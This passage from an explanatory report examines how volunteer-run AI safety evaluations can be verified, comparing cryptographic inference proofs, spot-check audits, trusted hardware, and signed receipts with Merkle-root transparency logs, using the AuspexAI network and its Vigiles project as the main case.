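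Proving the 100-million-token evaluation in requests of 4,096 tokens would take an RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with 96 gigabytes of memory, about 26 days. At 6.4 cents per request, the proofs would cost about $1,560, compared with BeeNet's price of $8 for that many tokens. Donors would also have to upload about 3.5 terabytes of proofs for 400 megabytes of text.

Checking these proofs would take one processor core more than five days. If the coordinator owned the same card, it could replay every answer in just over three hours, because the card processes 4,096 tokens in about half a second with standard software. For an open-weight model, rerunning the evaluation therefore takes less computing than proving it. Proofs become useful when the checker doesn't have the parameters or a suitable card.

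Few donors could produce the proofs anyway. With the smaller Qwen3 model, Sable used 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an RTX 5090 could supply, but also 72 gigabytes of ordinary memory, more than most home computers have.

Sable's whole-number models also behave slightly differently from the originals. They scored 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower on a test of general knowledge. On 1,319 arithmetic problems, the whole-number version of Qwen3-32B began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A researcher measuring behaviour could wrongly attribute a change like this to the original model.

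A coordinator could reduce the computation spent on proofs by requesting them for only a few randomly chosen answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for commercial AI services. The provider proves how far its model's scores were from those of a full-precision version, and the auditor looks for differences too large for rounding to explain. By the earlier spot-check formula, about 3,000 audits give a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10 percent of requests, even if each audit of a false answer has only a 1 percent chance of detecting it. That many audits would add little work for a service that handles billions of requests a day, and Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1 percent.

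Volunteer projects are too small to benefit in the same way. In the earlier example, each of 50 donors supplies only 1,000 answers, so the coordinator couldn't audit 3,000 from any of them. Guo and colleagues also assume that cheats want to save money and cheat on at least a tenth of requests, but a saboteur could have another motive and cheat less often.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check a sample of the calculation behind each answer. The computer commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only the parts along a few random paths through it. This cut proving time for a 7-billion-parameter model from minutes to milliseconds. A partial check is weaker than a full proof, however, and a coordinator that already has the model can replay the answer instead.

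### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is much faster than cryptographic proof, but the coordinator has to trust the manufacturer. The chip runs a program in a protected area that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. It then uses a built-in key to sign an attestation identifying the software that ran. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 percent on Nvidia's H100, compared with 41 to 50 times the computing for a Sable proof.

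In a volunteer project, an attestation could show that a donor's machine had loaded the coordinator's program and the right model file. If that program also signed its answers, the donor couldn't edit them unnoticed. The attestation wouldn't show that the program was free of bugs or that the prompts were well chosen, and the coordinator would still have to choose the random seeds.

The protection also has limits that matter more in a home than in a data centre. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that Nvidia's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Locked doors and guards help prevent these in a data centre, but a donor has the machine on their desk and can take as long as they like to attack it. Yao and colleagues add that attackers may learn secrets from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes.

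Few donors could currently use protected computing on graphics cards. Guo and colleagues say that only specific Nvidia hardware supports it, and home gaming cards don't appear to. Some donors rent data-centre cards, as Luke Durant did when he found GIMPS's 2024 prime with cloud machines in 17 countries. These donors could supply attestations if their cloud company offers the feature, and they would have no physical access to the card. But a safety project with the money could rent those cards itself and wouldn't need to check a stranger's work.

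## What do signed receipts and public logs prove?

Few donors can supply cryptographic proofs, but any project can keep signed records of who returned what and publish them so that any later change can be detected. AuspexAI, a donation-only network that calls itself a BOINC for AI safety research, does this for every experiment and promises that its results will be "re-verifiable, forever".

The network is still tiny. AuspexAI (2026) created the repository for its donor software on 27 April 2026, and at the end of May the repository had no stars, watchers or copies. The latest release listed on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is dated 14 June (PyPI, 2026). One account publishes all four of the network's packages there, which suggests a very small team. The network is in closed beta, so a maintainer has to admit each researcher.

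The first safety project on the network is Vigiles, which will study how the behaviour of language-model agents drifts as they interact. Its first experiment is a continuous week-long run. AuspexAI's *Vigiles* (2026) described the project in late May as "not yet started". By mid-June, AuspexAI reported that its first research project was running experiments on volunteers' machines, but it did not say what they tested or how many people took part. No findings seem to have appeared since.

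### One experiment from plan to public log

The researcher writes a plan, signs it and uploads it. Making a digital signature requires a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A maintainer must approve the plan before the coordinator sends out any work.

Each work unit carries a hash of the experiment's plan. The donor's client stores the first hash it receives for an experiment and rejects later work with a different one. This stops anyone from getting approval for a harmless plan and then sending the same donors something else. A donor who joins after a swap has no earlier hash to compare against, so they still have to trust the coordinator to have kept the original plan.

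The client runs the researcher's program in a sandbox, which restricts what the program can do to the donor's computer. The program sends its prompts to a language model, which the client runs at temperature zero so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The client then signs the result with a key it created during installation.

The coordinator compares copies from several donors and accepts the answer they agree on. At the end of the experiment, it combines the accepted results into a Merkle root, signs the root and enters it in Rekor, a public transparency log. The log's operator can add to it but can't rewrite it without others being able to notice.

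The researcher downloads the results with their inputs, signatures and log entry. AuspexAI's software checks all of these before it loads the data for analysis, and has no option to skip them. The network eventually stops supplying the data, so the researcher has to keep a copy. The researcher can use the root to confirm that the copy is intact, but not to restore a lost one.

### A Merkle root for four results

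As described earlier, donors can use a Merkle tree to commit to their answers before a spot check. Here, the coordinator builds one from everyone's accepted results.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose each result has a two-digit fingerprint. To join two fingerprints, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add them and keep the last two digits. For 12 and 47, the sum is 36 + 329 = 365, so the joined fingerprint is 65.

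| | Original results | After someone edits the third |
|---|---|---|
| Four results | 12, 47, 83, 35 | 12, 47, 84, 35 |
| Two pairs | 65, 94 | 65, 97 |
| Root | 53 | 74 |

If the public log contains the root, 53, anyone with all four results can recompute it and notice the edit. Someone with only the third result can check that result if they also get the fourth result's fingerprint, 35, and the first pair's, 65. They join the third result's fingerprint, 83, with 35 to get 94, then join 65 with 94 to get 53, which matches the log.

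With two digits, it would be easy to find other results that also lead to 53, which a real hash prevents.

### False answers with valid signatures

The client is open source, so it isn't hard for a donor to change the temperature, or to make the client skip the model and answer every prompt with "I can't help with that". The altered client signs these invented refusals with a valid key, and if the coordinator accepts them, it adds them to the tree and logs the root. Years later, every signature and hash will still be correct, because nobody has changed the refusals since the client signed them.

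| Step | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and approved plan | Who submitted the plan and that a maintainer accepted it | The experiment may be badly designed |
| Donor's signature | Which key signed the result, and that nobody altered it on the way | The donor may have invented it |
| Matching copies | Several accounts returned the same answer | One person may own the accounts |
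| Merkle root in a public log | The accepted results existed by a certain date and haven't changed | They may have been false from the start |

AuspexAI also puts a hash of each input into the tree. The tree then shows that the coordinator recorded a given result as the answer to that input, but not that anyone ran the model on it. AuspexAI therefore goes too far when it argues that cryptography establishes that a result "was produced from" given parameters.

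Chueayen (2026) also corrected a similar overstatement in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, which proposes a format for signed records of what an AI system decided. According to the July draft, a reader could use the record to verify "what was decided". In the August draft, Chueayen changed this to "what the issuer's signing key attested was decided". The format is a company's proposal rather than a standard, but the new wording is right.

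The issuer matters on AuspexAI too, because the coordinator chooses the donors, compares their answers and signs the root. The coordinator makes every signature in the chain except the donors'. But anyone can enrol a machine anonymously, so a dishonest coordinator could create a hundred donors and sign results for all of them. A reader who doesn't trust the coordinator has to rerun some of the work.

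REE, the other small safety project, keeps its record on GitHub. Donors can inspect each results file before their machine uploads it, which protects their privacy but also lets them edit the file. The public history would show which account uploaded the file, but not whether a network had been trained.

Logs are more useful against changes made later. A researcher who wanted to remove a few embarrassing transcripts, or was pressured to by the model's developer, couldn't do so without changing the root. But the researcher could run an experiment three times and publish only the best run. All three roots should be in the log if the runs finished, though readers would have to look for them. A run the researcher abandoned might leave no root.

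The researcher's own program also decides when to stop collecting results. Unless the locked plan includes a stopping rule, the researcher can stop when the results look favorable.

### How independent are the donors?

Of these steps, only replication gives any evidence that donors ran the model, and only if different people run the copies. In April 2026, AuspexAI planned to run the first experiment on its "existing lab cluster". Comparing results from three machines in one lab can reveal a faulty graphics card, but it can't catch an owner who falsifies the results on all three.

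The same problem remains if the first few volunteers join a network made up mostly of the lab's machines. Suppose one person owns 8 of 20 machines and the coordinator sends each work unit to three machines at random. That person would then hold at least two of the three copies for about a third of the work units.

AuspexAI lets donors link their machine to a GitHub account, which makes it somewhat harder for one person to pose as many. But one person can open several accounts. Researchers can see how many donors took part but not who they were, so they can't judge whether the donors were independent. The coordinator could help by reporting, without naming anyone, how many results had matching copies from donors it knows to be different people.

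Early releases couldn't test replication properly, because the task was a placeholder that copied its input to its output. A donor could have copied the input by hand and matched everyone else's answer. The placeholder was a sensible way to test whether the system could deliver, sign and compare results, but a valid log entry from such a test is not evidence of how a language model behaves.

The sandbox was permissive too, letting the placeholder read almost anything on the computer that the donor could, including settings that sometimes contain passwords. That access hardly matters for a program that repeats its input, but it would for a stranger's research code. AuspexAI still described both the placeholder and the permissive sandbox in its release of 14 June, though the description may have been out of date, since the network reported running real experiments at about the same time. Donors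 should find out whether the description is still accurate before they install the software.

### Will honest copies match?

AuspexAI asks researchers for deterministic experiments, which give the same result every time. But a language model's output can differ between honest runs even at temperature zero, so a coordinator that requires identical text may reject honest work.

This is especially a problem for Vigiles, because two honest copies of a week-long conversation between agents could have nothing in common. The researcher could make each round a separate work unit and give every donor the accepted transcript so far. AuspexAI's software can run experiments in rounds like this, but each round would have to wait for enough donors to answer. At ten minutes a round, a week allows about 1,000 rounds. It is unclear whether Vigiles will work this way.

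Fixing the temperature at zero also limits what researchers can study. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries at its normal temperature may never give it at zero, however often donors repeat the prompt. The example evaluation in earlier sections took five random samples per prompt, which AuspexAI's client wouldn't allow. A researcher could reword the prompts instead, but that measures something slightly different.

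### Using the log for an outside check

The log is more useful if someone outside the project replays part of the experiment. Once the root is public, a reviewer can pick 300 answers at random, ask for them with their neighbouring fingerprints, and run them through a trusted copy of the model. The public root prevents the researcher from replacing bad answers after the reviewer has chosen. If all 300 pass, the earlier spot-check rule would limit false answers to about 1 percent of the set. Even generating 300 answers of 2,000 tokens from scratch takes under two hours at 100 tokens per second.

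The reviewer would need to see the original text. AuspexAI doesn't plan to publish Vigiles's raw transcripts by default, because some may contain harmful material. It intends to publish totals, redacted excerpts and invented examples. Readers can't check a redacted excerpt against the root, because removing even one word changes the text's fingerprint. Vigiles could show the reviewer a sample of complete transcripts in confidence and publish the findings.

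AuspexAI could also list submitted and verified tasks separately, as kuber.studio does in *Observed work, with its provenance attached*, a page for a small project that runs calculations in volunteers' browsers. The page warns that "unverified receipts do not certify coverage", meaning they don't prove that a donor searched the part of the problem the donor claimed.

### Recognition without scores

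AuspexAI gives donors no money or tokens, and it has no leaderboards, scores or badges. Without a leaderboard, donors have less reason to fake work for credit. They get a signed receipt for accepted work, and researchers must acknowledge their help in publications. But a paper may take a year to appear, and anonymous donors can be thanked only as a group.

Donors to other projects liked a rising score partly because it showed that their computer was doing something useful. AuspexAI's client gives donors similar feedback on a page only they can see, which shows their receipts and a log of recent activity. A donor who leaves can delete their key and local records, but the receipts stay in the coordinator's log without a name attached. Without the key, the donor presumably couldn't prove that the receipts were theirs.

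AuspexAI has five trust tiers, from anonymous donors up to maintainers. A donor's tier affects which work they can get and how much their answer counts towards a quorum. This makes it harder for someone with fifty anonymous accounts to outvote established donors. But if a maintainer's answer can outweigh two strangers', the result depends mostly on trusting the maintainer. Linking a GitHub account also makes donors eligible for "unique" work units, which may mean ones that no other donor repeats. If so, those results would need some check other than a quorum.

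Donors can block particular researchers or accept work only from those they choose. The client is also designed to reject sensitive experiments unless the donor agrees to each one. In May, however, the coordinator didn't yet label such experiments, so the client couldn't identify them. Projects like Vigiles, which AuspexAI rates as a medium risk for misuse, need this label.

Donors should be allowed to refuse work, but this makes replication weaker for the most sensitive experiments. Suppose two of a network's 20 donors collude. If everyone takes part and each work unit goes to three donors, the pair holds two of the three copies for 1.6 percent of the work units. If only five donors accept a sensitive experiment, including the pair, the figure is 30 percent. The coordinator should therefore replay more of the answers when few donors take part.

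There is no evidence yet that any of these incentives work. The most useful measure would be the share of new donors who still return accepted results after six months or a year. AuspexAI could also randomly show some newcomers a running total of their work and others only their receipts, then compare how many stay. If one in six normally stayed and seeing the total raised this to one in four, the experiment would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A closed beta is too small for that, so for now the project would learn more by asking people why they leave.

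The trust tiers are easier to test. Maintainers could ask a few helpers to submit false results from ordinary accounts and count how many the coordinator accepts. They could also rerun a random sample of jobs from each tier to check whether donors in the higher tiers make fewer errors. To test whether the right to refuse works, they could record how many donors accept each sensitive experiment and ask them afterwards whether the description had prepared them for what their computer ran.
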